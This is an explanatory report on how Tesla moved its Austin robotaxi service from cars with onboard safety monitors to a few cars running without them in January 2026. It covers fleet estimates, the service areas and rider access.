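# How Tesla structured its January 2026 unsupervised robotaxi launch in Austin

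## How did Tesla's Austin service work before January 2026?

Tesla opened its ride-hailing service, Tesla Robotaxi, in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. A robotaxi is a taxi that passengers order through an app and that software drives, with nobody at the wheel. The Austin service only partly met that definition for its first seven months, because every car with a paying passenger also carried a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who watched the drive and could stop the car. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began sending out a few cars with no employee inside. How big a change this was depends on what the monitors had been doing until then.

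### Driver assistance and driverless service

The cars were Model Y SUVs running a version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the software that Tesla also sells to its customers. FSD steers, brakes, accelerates and navigates traffic using only cameras. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already had driverless taxis in Austin, and its cars use lasers and radar as well as cameras. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system in a customer's car. As Condon (2025) pointed out on the day of the launch in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*, the owner has to sit in the driver's seat and watch the road, ready to take control at any moment.

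The engineering body SAE grades driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. FSD as customers use it is at level 2, where the software performs the driving tasks while a human supervises and is responsible for the result. At level 4 the software does all the driving within some set of conditions, such as one city in fair weather, and no one in the car has to be ready to take over. The two can look identical to a passenger except on the rare trip when the software makes an error that a level 2 supervisor would have to catch and a level 4 car would have to handle alone, if only by pulling over safely. Because such trips are rare, a few smooth rides on video are weak evidence that a car can drive without a supervisor. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*, an article from an electric-vehicle news site that is often sharply critical of Tesla, puts FSD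 at level 2 because it cannot yet drive reliably over tens of thousands of miles.

Musk said before the launch that the robotaxis would run an improved version of FSD. But in October, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, told investors that the customer and Robotaxi versions were "mostly the same" in algorithms and architecture, according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The customer version had a few extra features, such as telling the car where to park. The Austin service therefore differed from a customer's Tesla mainly in having limits on where and when the cars drove, and people to watch them.

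### The launch of 22 June 2025

Tesla held no kickoff event and did not publish its fleet size. Condon reported 10 or 12 cars, Bloomberg News' *Tesla’s Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* (2025) reported 10 to 20, and Nedelea's *Tesla Robotaxi Goes Live* (2025) reported about 20. Musk had indicated that he wanted to start with about a dozen.

Tesla hand-picked the first riders from retail investors and social media personalities who already liked the company, and charged them a flat $4.20 a trip. The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight and could stop running in bad weather. They carried passengers only inside a mapped boundary, called a geofence. It covered roughly 30 square miles of south Austin, excluding the airport, where Tesla had done extra mapping and testing, according to Electrek's *Whoopsie! Uh oh! Here’s all of Tesla Robotaxi’s goofs and gaffes*, a list of mishaps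 from the first three days. When rain approached on one of those days, Tesla's support staff phoned some riders, told them to get out, and had the cars drop them in a park. The riders later hailed another robotaxi, so rain may not have been the only reason they were dropped off.

The service opened about two hours late on the first day, and some riders waited a long time or had to walk to find their car. Tesla released no figures, but Elluswamy posted a photograph of the control room. Fortune reported that a screen in the photograph showed 112 rides and 499 miles, or about 4.5 miles per ride.

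Tesla also monitored the cars from outside. A remote operator is an employee who follows a car over a data link and can advise it, authorise a manoeuvre or move it. A chase car is a second Tesla, with a human driver, that follows a robotaxi through traffic. Condon reported remote monitoring at the launch and Nedelea reported chase cars, so three people may have been watching a passenger's trip on the first day, one in the robotaxi, one working remotely and one in a chase car.

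Little of this was unique to Tesla. A month before the launch, Fortune (2025) noted that many robotaxi companies had started with limited service areas, employees in the passenger or back seat, and a restricted list of riders. It also noted that Texas regulated robotaxis more loosely than California.

### What the monitor could do from the passenger seat

On Austin's city streets, the monitor sat in the front passenger seat, without a steering wheel or pedals. The job was mainly to stop the car. Wccftech (2025) described "emergency stop" and "pull over" commands within easy reach on the car's screen. Many of the first livestreams also showed the monitor gripping a handle on the right side of the seat. Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025) suggested that the handle might hold emergency controls but could not confirm it. Fortune found it unclear what influence,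 if any, the monitors had over the car, or whether someone was sometimes driving it remotely.

Riders' videos show that the monitor could stop the car, but could take over the driving only once it was standing still. In one, a robotaxi was approaching a parking spot when a UPS truck stopped ahead and began to reverse towards it. The monitor already had a finger over a button marked "stop in lane", and pressed it when the robotaxi did not seem to be stopping by itself. The car stayed still while the truck backed up, with just enough room. In another case, a robotaxi had dropped off its rider and was leaving the parking lot when it nearly ran into a parked car. The monitor stopped it, then apparently got out, walked round to the driver's seat and drove it away.

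A stop button could not have fixed some other incidents. On a trip with the former podcaster Rob Maurer, the car started a left turn, swerved back onto its earlier path, and drove for a while in a lane meant for oncoming traffic. No one was coming the other way, though a driver behind honked. If the monitor had pressed "stop in lane" at that point, the car would have stopped on the wrong side of the road. On another trip, the rider pressed the "pull over" button to get out early, and the car stopped in the middle of a left-turn lane. Tesla's support staff resolved the problem in about a minute by resuming the ride and sending the car on to a petrol station.

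A later Next Web article, *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*, defines an onboard monitor as a person in the car who can grab the wheel. That definition fits someone in the driver's seat much better than the Austin monitors of summer 2025, who sat in the passenger seat. Electrek judged the passenger seat "undoubtedly less safe" than the driver's, but thought the added risk was modest while the cars stayed on slower surface streets.

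### Why monitors moved to the driver's seat

Tesla extended the service to highways on 1 September 2025, and on those trips the monitor moved behind the wheel. Tesla explained in a post on X, quoted by ArenaEV (2025), that the change applied only to trips with highway driving and was a "self-imposed cautious first step". The change makes sense because stopping in lane is a tolerable emergency measure at 25 miles an hour in a parking lot or on a side street, but is dangerous on a freeway, where the traffic behind is moving fast. The safer response there is often to steer or keep going, which requires someone with access to the wheel and pedals.

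Electrek suspected that Tesla also wanted to avoid a new Texas law on automated vehicles, Senate Bill 2807, which took effect the same day. Burnett also noted the timing in *Tesla moves its robotaxi monitors to the driver’s seat*. By Electrek's account, the law required operators of truly driverless cars to report safety data, file plans for dealing with first responders, and show that a failing car could bring itself to a safe stop. The law applied to systems at level 4 or 5, and Electrek argued that putting an employee in the driver's seat would return the service to level 2, which the law didn't cover.

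The seating plan counts against Electrek's explanation, though the timing is suggestive. Klender's *Elon Musk says Tesla will take Safety Drivers out of Robotaxi* describes monitors staying in the front passenger seat on ordinary city trips in Austin after 1 September. If Tesla had needed a person behind the wheel to escape the new law, it would have needed one on those trips as well. Tesla's own explanation, unlike Electrek's, accounts for the difference in seating between city and highway trips. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla ran a similar service, an employee sat in the driver's seat on every trip, and there Elluswamy did give regulation as the reason.

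### The target of the end of 2025

Musk said in 2019 that driverless Tesla taxis would be on the road the next year, and he repeated the prediction a year later. In July 2025 he forecast that the service would reach half the US population by the end of that year. Reuters later reported that it had not.

The target for removing the monitors was narrower and easier to check. In September Musk wrote that the safety driver was there only for the first few months, "to be extra safe", and that there should be none by the end of the year. Klender took this to cover the Bay Area as well as Austin. On the investor call of 22 October, Musk limited the promise to Austin. He first said that there would be no safety drivers in "at least large parts of Austin" by the end of the year, then that there would be none "at least in parts of Austin" within a few months. "Safety driver" was a loose term, since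 nobody sat in the driver's seat on city trips in Austin. Elluswamy was clearer on the same call, saying that Tesla was on track to take the person out of the car altogether, starting in Austin.

Musk also said Tesla meant to be "paranoid" about deployment because a single accident would make headlines worldwide. In a new city, he said, it would keep an employee in the car for perhaps three months even if regulators did not ask for one, in case an awkward intersection caused trouble on one trip in 10,000. At the first day's pace of 112 rides, the Austin cars would have needed about three months to complete 10,000 trips and encounter one such problem on average. The fleet did not stay at that pace, and by the October call it had driven more than 250,000 miles in Austin, but a few weeks of good rides still could not have justified removing the employee.

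In early December, at an event held by his AI company xAI, Musk said that robotaxis without safety monitors were about three weeks away and that unsupervised driving was "pretty much solved" apart from validation. On the weekend of 13 and 14 December, an Austin resident filmed a black Model Y driving through the city with nobody in it. *Tesla Is Finally Letting Robotaxis Drive Solo In Austin* (Kothari, 2025) reported that Musk confirmed on the Sunday that testing had begun with no one in the car. Observers spotted a second empty Model Y around the same time. Some Tesla fans immediately ordered rides through the app to see whether their cars would come without a monitor, but the cars still had monitors, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk says Tesla is now testing driverless robotaxis*.

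An empty car is a real test of the software in that nobody aboard can press stop. It puts no passenger at risk, but it still endangers other people on the road. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi spotted without a safety driver in Austin* called the test "a terrifying leap of faith" because Tesla had published no detailed safety data to justify it and its cars had crashed even with monitors aboard.

Tesla's own people then took rides without a safety monitor. On 24 December Musk posted that a Tesla with no monitor had driven him all around Austin the previous Sunday. Benzinga (2025) reported the post and a video from Elluswamy, who was riding in the back of a robotaxi with no monitor. Elluswamy's video is the better evidence, because Musk said he had been in the passenger seat, presumably the one the monitors normally used, and did not say whether its stop controls were working.

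Tesla met this target only in part. Before the end of 2025 it had run empty cars through Austin and carried its own employees without a monitor, which might count as delivery if Musk's words are read as a statement about what the cars could do. But the promise was about a taxi service, and by that measure Tesla missed. No member of the public rode without a monitor in any part of Austin that year, let alone in large parts of it, and the Bay Area cars kept their drivers. Outlets critical of Tesla and those friendly to it describe this in much the same way. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* says Musk "technically delivered", though only for employee testing and internal rides. *Tesla Robotaxi ride-hailing without a Safety Monitor proves to be difficult*, an article from the friendlier site Teslarati reposted by Briefly, also credits Tesla with meeting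 the date only for company employees.

Tesla made the same distinction in its summary of the quarter, dating the start of driverless testing to December and the first removal of monitors from customer rides to January. Public rides without monitors began on 22 January 2026, about three weeks late, in only a few of the cars.

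## What did Tesla announce, and how was the fleet mixed?

Tesla announced the change on Thursday, 22 January 2026, in posts on X by Musk and Elluswamy, both sharing a rider's video. Musk's post made the headlines, but Elluswamy gave more detail about the fleet. He wrote that only a few cars would run without a monitor, alongside cars that still had one.

### The posts of 22 January

The first post came from a rider, X user Tsla99T, who wrote "I am in a robotaxi without safety monitor" and attached a video. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Is Now Publicly Driving With Nobody Inside* identifies the rider as a former Tesla AI engineer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Made Tesla Fans Think Unsupervised Robotaxis Had Arrived* (2026) says the rider filmed the video from the back seat while the car waited at a red light with nobody in the driver's seat. In a follow-up post, reproduced in TeslaMagz's *Tesla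 launches unsupervised robotaxi rides in Austin* (2026), the rider had moved to the front passenger seat, where the monitor would normally have been.

Musk shared the video and announced that robotaxi trips had begun in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". He congratulated Tesla's AI team and used the rest of the post to recruit for it. Claims Journal (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report of the launch, printed the post in full. Musk suggested that solving "real-world AI" would probably lead to artificial general intelligence, and that the problem would be 100 times harder for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, than for cars. He did not say how many cars were involved or mention that most of the fleet still had monitors.

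Reid (2026) reports in *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* that Elluswamy reshared the same clip and added two sentences about the rollout. Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026), time-stamped 1:38 p.m. in Austin, covered both executives' posts, so both had posted by early afternoon. About three hours later, Levin (2026) noted in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* that a chase car seemed to be following the taxi in one rider's video.

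Tesla's shares closed up 4.2% that day at $449.36, according to CBT News' *Tesla tests driverless robotaxi service in Austin*. Teslarati's launch story, now available only as extracts in Briefly's *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor*, reported that Tesla had removed everyone but the rider from the car for the first time, but only in part of the fleet.

### What Elluswamy's post committed Tesla to

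Elluswamy began by writing that rides "without any safety monitors are now publicly available in Austin". The word "publicly" distinguishes these rides from the ones Tesla's own people had taken in December. But he did not say which members of the public could get such a ride, whether they would pay for it, or whether they could request it. The first rider was a former Tesla engineer, whose ride is weak evidence that the general public had access. Gizmodo could not tell whether Tsla99T had ridden as a paying customer. It thought Tesla was more likely giving previews to loyal influencers, but acknowledged that paying customers might have been taking such rides without posting about them. TeslaMagz wrote that Tesla had opened the rides to paying customers.

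Elluswamy's wording was also slightly broader than Musk's. Musk wrote that there was no monitor "in the car", which would be true even if an employee was watching from a chase car. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026) called his statement technically true for that reason. Elluswamy wrote "without any safety monitors", which a reader could take to mean that nobody was watching. If Tesla uses "safety monitor" only for the employee inside the car, the two men made the same claim.

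Elluswamy said that Tesla was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles". Tesla knew how many it had prepared but chose not to give a number.

He added that these cars were "mixed in with the broader robotaxi fleet with safety monitors", which means that most of the Austin service had not changed. Some coverage overlooked this. Tesla North wrote that the change removed the last layer of human oversight and made the service "truly autonomous", but correctly reported in the next paragraph that only a handful of Model Ys were running without safety monitors.

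Electrek took the mixing as a sign that Tesla lacked confidence. It argued that Tesla could have removed all the monitors at once if unsupervised driving were "pretty much solved", as Musk had said in December. This is a little unfair to Musk, because he had made an exception for validation, and running a few cars first is one way to validate a system. Electrek did grant that the gradual approach was more responsible than what Musk had been promising, and that Waymo had also phased out its safety drivers.

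Elluswamy ended the post by promising that "the ratio will increase over time". He presumably meant the number of cars without monitors relative to the number with them, or to the whole fleet. The two are nearly the same when few cars lack monitors. Either ratio also depends on how many monitored cars Tesla runs. If two cars out of 45 have no monitor and Tesla retires 25 of the others, the unsupervised share rises from 4.4% to 10%. If Tesla instead doubles the unsupervised cars to four but expands the fleet to 100, the share falls to 4%. Checking the promise therefore requires both the number of unsupervised cars and the size of the fleet.

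"Over time" is even vaguer, and journalists interpreted it differently. Levin took Elluswamy to mean that the rollout would be slow at first. Molla (2026), in *The vast majority of Tesla Robotaxi rides in Austin*, wrote that Tesla had said the ratio would increase quickly. Tesla North added that more cars would come "as confidence grows", which sounds like a condition for expanding. Elluswamy wrote none of this, and he did not name a date, a number of cars, or a result, such as a distance driven without a crash, that would lead Tesla to remove more monitors.

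Musk was a bit more specific on Tesla's earnings call six days later. He said Tesla was being very cautious because it wanted no injuries or serious accidents, but that the amount of autonomy would "increase dramatically, I think, every month essentially". That implies a pace, though "amount of autonomy" could refer to cars, trips or miles. Electrek wrote on launch day that if Tesla was still running mostly supervised cars six months later, that would show the real state of the technology.

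### What a rider found in each kind of car

Riders ordered every robotaxi through the same app, whether or not the car had a monitor. According to Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi*, the rider entered a destination inside the service area, saw the estimated fare and wait, checked the number plate when the car arrived, got in, fastened the seatbelt and tapped "Start". The app ran only on iPhones at the time. It does not seem to have let riders choose a car without a monitor, because David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast who went to Austin to find one, had to keep ordering rides to see which kind came.

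Most cars had a Tesla employee in one of the front seats. On city streets the employee normally sat in the passenger seat, but Moss reported in late January that his monitor had been in the driver's seat for five rides in a row, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026).

In a car without a monitor, both front seats were empty when the rider got in, and TeslaMagz reported that riders could sit in the front passenger seat. The cars were Model Ys and still had a steering wheel and pedals, but riders could not drive them. Early riders' accounts, summarised by Tesla North, suggest that pulling on the steering wheel brought up a warning on the screen without giving the rider control, and that the car would pull over if the rider kept interfering.

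The locked wheel is a difference from FSD in a customer's car. Tesla had evidently decided not to use the passenger as a backup driver, which is consistent with a level 4 service. The locked wheel shows Tesla's intent, but it does not show that the software could cope without help from someone outside the car.

### How many cars had no monitor?

Tesla published no fleet size in January, so there are only outside estimates for the launch. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that the first official count, 42 cars for all of Texas, came out on 28 May, when new state registration rules took effect.

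The most specific estimate is in Molla's article, which says observers at the time put the number at two cars without monitors out of roughly 45, or 4.4%. Tesla North estimated the Austin fleet at around 50, which would make two cars 4% of it. If its "handful" meant as many as five, the share would be 10%. Electrek wrote of "30-some cars" in Austin, and two out of 35 is 5.7%. Reid's total of about 135 is the wrong one to use for Austin because it also covers the San Francisco Bay Area, where every car had an employee at the wheel.

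Even the figure of two cars is uncertain. *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year* (Dnistran, 2026) reports that Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that counts robotaxis from riders' reports and number plates, later showed only one car giving rides without a monitor on 22 January. One car out of 45 would be 2.2%. But a video that the Tesla enthusiast Joe Tegtmeyer posted on launch day shows two robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind, and Electrek counted both as cars without monitors.

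Both numbers could be right, because the tracker leaves out cars it classes as test vehicles, including those that run without a safety driver before they open to the public. If the second car in the video had no passengers, the tracker might have classed it as a test vehicle. Or the volunteers may have missed it. By all of these estimates, at least nine out of ten Austin cars had monitors.

### How Robotaxi Tracker counts cars

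Much of what outsiders know about the fleet comes from this one website. Ethan McKanna, a 19-year-old engineering student at Texas A&M University, had built it by December 2025. He interned on Tesla's Robotaxi team the following summer, as The Next Web pointed out, but that was well after the January counts.

Robotaxi Tracker bases its count of cars on reports from passersby and riders. According to the April 2026 version of its *Methodology*, someone who spots a robotaxi signs in, enters the number plate, uploads at least one photograph, and gives the car's colours and the area where they saw it. An administrator checks the plate's format, looks at the photograph and rules out duplicates. The car then goes into the database with the date of its first sighting. Riders can log their trips in a similar way, with a screenshot as proof.

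The tracker counts only cars that someone photographs, and the site warns that this may miss a large part of the fleet. This matters most for the cars without monitors, because when there are only one or two of them in a city the size of Austin, missing one could halve the count. The standard submission details also have no separate entry for whether a monitor was aboard, so that information has to come from the photographs, the optional notes or another report. McKanna said in August that cars he had earlier marked as supervised were now giving unsupervised rides. "Unsupervised car" therefore describes how Tesla was using a car when someone saw it, and Tesla could put a monitor back in the next day.

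The tracker can also make the fleet look bigger than it is. Its growth chart for Tesla adds each car on the date someone first spotted it and never removes it. If Tesla has 40 cars and replaces ten of them with new ones with new plates, the chart rises to 50 even though the fleet is still 40. Electrek thought something like this was happening in January, when most of the "new" robotaxis appeared to be newer Model Ys with added hardware that Tesla was using to update the fleet. This might explain part of the gap between the 34 Austin cars in Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Fleet Is Only 34 Cars* (2025) and the estimates of 45 to 50 a few weeks later. If the fleet had stayed at 34, two cars without monitors would have been 5.9% of it.

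The one good outside check on the tracker's method came in May, when Tesla had to register its Texas robotaxis. Tesla reported 42, and Dnistran noted that the volunteers' tracker listed 39 cars without monitors in the state at the time. But the volunteers had had four months to find those cars, and the tracker was less accurate in August, when McKanna found that some of its figures had been lagging and that many more cars were running without monitors than it had shown. Its count for 22 January, the first day of a service with one or two such cars, deserves less trust than its May count.

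### Cars in the fleet and cars on the road

All of these totals are for cars that someone had seen at some point, and the number carrying passengers on a given day was much smaller. By May the tracker listed 48 cars in Austin as giving rides and another 56 as inactive, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026).

To estimate how many cars are out at once, McKanna worked out how the app requests wait times from Tesla and set up a server to make the same request every five minutes for about ten points in the service areas. He counted the service as available at a point if Tesla returned a wait in minutes, and as unavailable if the app showed "high service demand" or an error. Electrek's *Tesla’s Robotaxi project in Austin is much smaller than Musk claims* (2025) reported that the Austin service was unavailable about 60% of the time in one week of December.

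The tracker estimates the number of cars by working out how few could produce these waits. A five-minute wait at one location implies a car within five minutes' drive, so short waits at two distant locations imply at least two cars. The low figure is the size of the largest group of sampled locations that would each need a separate car. The high figure is the smallest number of cars, placed at sampled locations, that could reach all of them. The published estimate is the geometric mean of the two, so bounds of two and eight would give an estimate of four. The result depends heavily on how accurate the app's wait times are, and wait times alone cannot show whether a car has a monitor.

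In December, McKanna guessed that between one and five cars were out at a time, fewer than the size of the fleet would suggest. The figure came from someone who had watched the depot. McKanna thought it fit both the erratic waits and his experience of repeatedly getting the same car, but he called the estimate speculative. Electrek put the number at fewer than ten.

Tesla's mileage suggests that five cars is too low, at least as an average. The tracker lists Tesla's reported total of paid miles in Austin as 250,000 on 22 October 2025 and 650,000 on 28 January 2026. That is 400,000 miles in 98 days, or about 4,100 a day. Five cars could only have covered that distance by averaging 34 miles an hour around the clock, without stopping to charge or wait for a passenger. Ten cars would have needed to average 17 miles an hour, which is still a lot for taxis on city streets. Unless Tesla's totals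 include miles from elsewhere, it must often have had more than ten cars out, even if it had very few out at other times.

This makes the 4.4% figure a poor guide to a rider's chances. If ten cars were working and two had no monitor, one working car in five would be unsupervised. If Tesla had parked both of those cars, a rider would have no chance of getting one. The odds also depended on where the rider was, because Tesla did not let the cars without monitors drive everywhere the others could.

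## Where could the unsupervised cars go, and who could request a ride?

In January 2026, Austin cars with monitors could carry passengers anywhere within an area of about 243 square miles. Cars without monitors had to stay within a much smaller part of that area, in south Austin. Neither Musk nor Elluswamy mentioned this restriction when announcing the rides, and readers could easily take Elluswamy's phrase "publicly available in Austin" to mean that the cars went everywhere. Reid wrote that Tesla was introducing the rides "across Austin".

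### How the service area grew in 2025

Riders see the service area as a map in the app. The figures in square miles seem to be outsiders' measurements of that map, so they differ. *Tesla robotaxi roundup* (Juurikas, 2025) put the area that opened in June 2025 at 15 to 20 square miles. Electrek put it at about 30 in launch week and at 20 in a later article.

Tesla enlarged the service area four times in 2025, in July, early August, late August and late October, according to Teslarati's *Tesla responds to Robotaxi skeptics with a massive move in Austin*. Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service Area in Austin Ahead of Public Launch* (2025) puts it at about 173 square miles after the late-August change, nearly ten times the outlet's figure for June. Briefly's *Tesla expands Robotaxi geofence, but not the garage* gives 170 square miles before the October change and 243 after it, a 43% increase.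 Electrek and Axios later gave 245 and 244, evidently for the same area. That was equal to nearly 80% of Austin's land area, according to TeslaMagz, and almost three times the 90 square miles that Waymo served in the city.

Electrek and Teslarati disagreed about how much a larger service area shows about Tesla's software. Electrek compared enlarging a geofence to drawing a bigger box, which costs nothing and needs no extra cars. Teslarati took the latest enlargement, in June 2026, as a sign that the software had become reliable enough for wider use. Electrek's view is more convincing for the 2025 enlargements, because every car had a monitor then and Tesla could add a neighbourhood without trusting the software to handle it alone. Enlarging the area probably does cost something, though, since Moss reported in late January that he saw four or five cars mapping it on every ride. The inner boundary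 better indicates Tesla's confidence, because it enclosed the streets where Tesla was willing to carry a customer with no employee aboard.

### The smaller area in south Austin

Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026) gives the clearest description of where the unsupervised cars could go, though it appeared more than four months after the launch, when Tesla had just expanded beyond that area. It reports that the service had been available throughout Austin, but the unsupervised cars "could only operate in a small part of South Austin". TeslaMagz also placed them in sections of south Austin. Quartz (2026) repeated Electrek's description and credited it, so it adds no independent confirmation.

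These accounts date from June, so Tesla could in principle have added the boundary after the rides began. The best evidence that it was there from the start is Tesla North's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxis Hit All of Austin in Massive Expansion*, which says that Tesla moved to unsupervised rides "in limited sections of the city" on 22 January. Levin did not mention any such limit on launch day.

Tesla does not appear to have published the size of the inner area in January, and there seems to be no outside measurement of it. Tesla may have started with the roughly 20 square miles where it opened the service in June 2025. This is a reasonable guess because that area was also in south Austin and Tesla's cars had driven there longest, but the shared location is the only evidence for it.

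On 31 March 2026 Tesla expanded the area open to unsupervised cars but left the overall service area unchanged. Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* described the unsupervised area as a "slightly larger" part of the overall service area and gave no figure for its size. The article reported that the overall area had grown to about 245 square miles, roughly 12 times its original size, but that growth was complete by October, before any customer had ridden without a monitor.

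Readers can easily confuse the area open to unsupervised cars with the area served by cars with monitors. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Zone in Austin More Than Doubles in Size* (2026), from a company that sells Tesla accessories, reported in June that the unsupervised zone had by some measures grown "roughly twelvefold", from 20 square miles to 245. But the 20 square miles were where Tesla had started with a monitor in every car. In April, Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* was accurate about Austin but could also mislead. It said that more than 40 robotaxis were operating in 244 square miles and that about a dozen of them were fully driverless, but did not mention that the dozen had to stay in one part of the area.

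### The change of 3 June 2026

On Wednesday 3 June, Tesla's robotaxi account posted "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area", as Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported. The service area expanded to include suburbs such as Pflugerville and Manor, and cars without a monitor could now travel anywhere in it. Teslarati listed Interstate 35, Tesla's Austin factory and the airport among the places covered. The original area had excluded the airport.

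Estimates of the new area's size differ widely. Teslarati wrote that Tesla had more than doubled the October area, which implies at least 486 square miles. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service to the entire Austin Metro Area* gave a figure of more than 4,000 square miles. The larger figure probably comes from reading "Austin Metro area" as the official metropolitan region, which covers whole counties, instead of measuring the map in the app. It would also mean that the area had grown more than sixteenfold, which Teslarati would be unlikely to describe as "more than doubled".

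| Date | Area of the whole service | Area for cars without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | 15 to 30 square miles | None |
| Late August 2025 | 170 to 177 square miles | None |
| Late October 2025 | 243 to 245 square miles | None |
| 22 January 2026 | Unchanged | Small part of south Austin, size unpublished |
| 31 March 2026 | Unchanged | Slightly larger, size unpublished |
| 3 June 2026 | More than doubled | Same as the whole service |

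Teslarati called the June change Tesla's fifth expansion of the geofence and said that the area had stayed the same since 26 October. It was counting enlargements of the whole service area, of which there had been four in 2025. Tesla North's August article fits this count, since it called the late-August enlargement the third. The March change enlarged only the area for cars without monitors, so Teslarati did not count it. As far as outlets reported, the June change was the second enlargement of that smaller area.

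The label "fifth expansion" is misleading for the unsupervised programme, because Tesla made the first four expansions before that programme carried any customers. Quartz wrote that each phase had roughly doubled the zone, which is also misleading, because the October enlargement of the whole service fell well short of doubling it and Electrek considered the March enlargement of the inner area slight.

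### Who could download the app, and who had to wait

At the June 2025 launch, riders needed an invitation. Within a week, Juurikas reported that Tesla was sending out new batches of invitations, and assumed that tens of thousands of people had asked for one. In August, Tesla obtained a Texas ride-hailing licence, which Tesla North described as the regulatory approval to operate the fleet.

Tesla opened its robotaxi app to the public on the night of 3 September 2025, when its robotaxi account announced that the app was "now available to all" and linked to Apple's app store. But Insurance Journal's *Tesla Says Its Robotaxi App Now Open to Public Riders* (2025) noted that the same post invited people to download the app to join a waitlist. Anyone with an iPhone could have the app, but Tesla still decided when they could order a car. The wait could be short, as Engadget's *Anyone can now download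 Tesla's iOS Robotaxi app* reported that Business Insider had already got in. People with Android phones could not join the waitlist.

This explains an apparent conflict in the coverage. Teslarati reported in September that the app was open to all iPhone users, while Hawkins (2026) wrote in The Verge's *Tesla is finally doing unsupervised robotaxi rides* that Tesla was still using a waitlist in January. Both can be true, because iPhone users could download the app and still have to wait for a ride. Judging from the summary in Briefly's *Tesla Robotaxi makes major expansion with official public app launch*, Teslarati also mentioned the waitlist and expected people who joined it earlier to ride sooner.

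Hawkins's account conflicts with Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Access Just Went Public on iOS* (2025), which reported on November 18 that people were getting access as soon as they downloaded or updated the app, "with no waitlist or approval delay". If that was right and Tesla did not reverse it, the waitlist had been gone for two months when Hawkins described it as still in use.

Tesla North relied on what several new users had reported that day. It quoted no announcement from Tesla and wrote only that the company had "seemingly" removed the obstacles. Some of the users were in Canada, where Tesla offered no rides, so "access" must have meant getting past the waiting screen. Tesla might have lifted the waitlist for good, or admitted everyone then on it and kept it for later arrivals. Hawkins mentioned the waitlist twice but did not cite anyone who was stuck on it. Briefly's *Tesla's 'Robotaxi'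 service is no Waymo* summarises a Fast Company article in which the writer described waiting before being allowed to hail a car, but that ride seems to have been in the Bay Area and could have happened before November.

Tesla's own instructions fit the November report better. In a copy of Tesla's guide from 17 January 2026, five days before the launch, the steps are to download the app, sign in with a Tesla account and enter a destination. Waiting for admission is not one of them. The guide also includes a sign-up for people outside the service area who want to be notified when the service reaches them. The Driven's *Tesla surprises many in Australia with quiet launch of Robotaxi App* (2025) reported that by December people in Australia could install the app, but then learned that they were outside the service area.

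Most iPhone users in Austin could probably order a ride in January without a long wait for approval, and Hawkins was probably describing the arrangement from the previous September. This is uncertain because Tesla North wrote in June 2026 that access "remains on an invite-only basis", which contradicts its own November report. It also seems to conflict with an April report from Houston by Axios, in which Tesla said that anyone with the app inside the service area could hail a ride. Tesla may have run the service differently in the two cities, or Tesla North may have repeated an old description.

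### What "publicly available" meant

Any waitlist that remained in January applied to the whole service, and no outlet reported a separate list for cars without monitors. A rider Tesla had admitted could order a robotaxi and might get one with nobody in the front seats.

Tesla North went further on launch day, writing that members of the public could now "hail" an unsupervised car. That is true only in the sense that a rider might be sent one, since Moss's repeated orders suggest that riders couldn't specifically request one. Tesla's guide has no step for choosing the kind of car, and nobody seems to have reported seeing such an option.

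Riders also couldn't tell from Tesla's use of the word "autonomous" whether an employee would be in the car. According to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi App Rolls Out Nationwide But Only For iPhone Users*, Tesla's FAQ in September described any ride with nobody in the driver's seat as autonomous. By that definition, rides with a monitor in the passenger seat were already autonomous, and the cars that appeared in January were not a new category.

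An ordinary customer could not order an unsupervised ride, so "publicly available" is defensible only if it means that such a customer could be given one. Even that depends on Tesla having offered the cars to everyone on the same terms, which Gizmodo doubted.

### Two trips in January 2026

Tesla has not explained how it assigned cars to riders, so what follows combines the known boundaries with some inference.

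Suppose a rider well inside the inner area wants to go two miles along ordinary streets to a restaurant that is also inside it. Either kind of car can make this trip. If Tesla sends a free car that can arrive soon, the chance of getting one without a monitor depends on which cars are free nearby. If Tesla is keeping its unsupervised cars for selected riders, a rider who isn't selected has no chance of getting one. The app would look the same in both cases. The rider might recognise the number plate from Robotaxi Tracker, but still couldn't be sure the car would come without a monitor, because Tesla can put one back into any car.

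Now suppose the same rider wants to go to a destination in north Austin that is outside the inner area but inside the outer one. The app accepts the trip, but an unsupervised car would have to stop at the inner boundary. Riders do not seem to have reported changing cars halfway, so Tesla must have sent a car with a monitor from the start, unless it made an exception to its boundary. If the route used a highway, the monitor would have sat behind the wheel. The return trip would also have needed a monitor, since an unsupervised car could not have driven to north Austin to pick up the rider.

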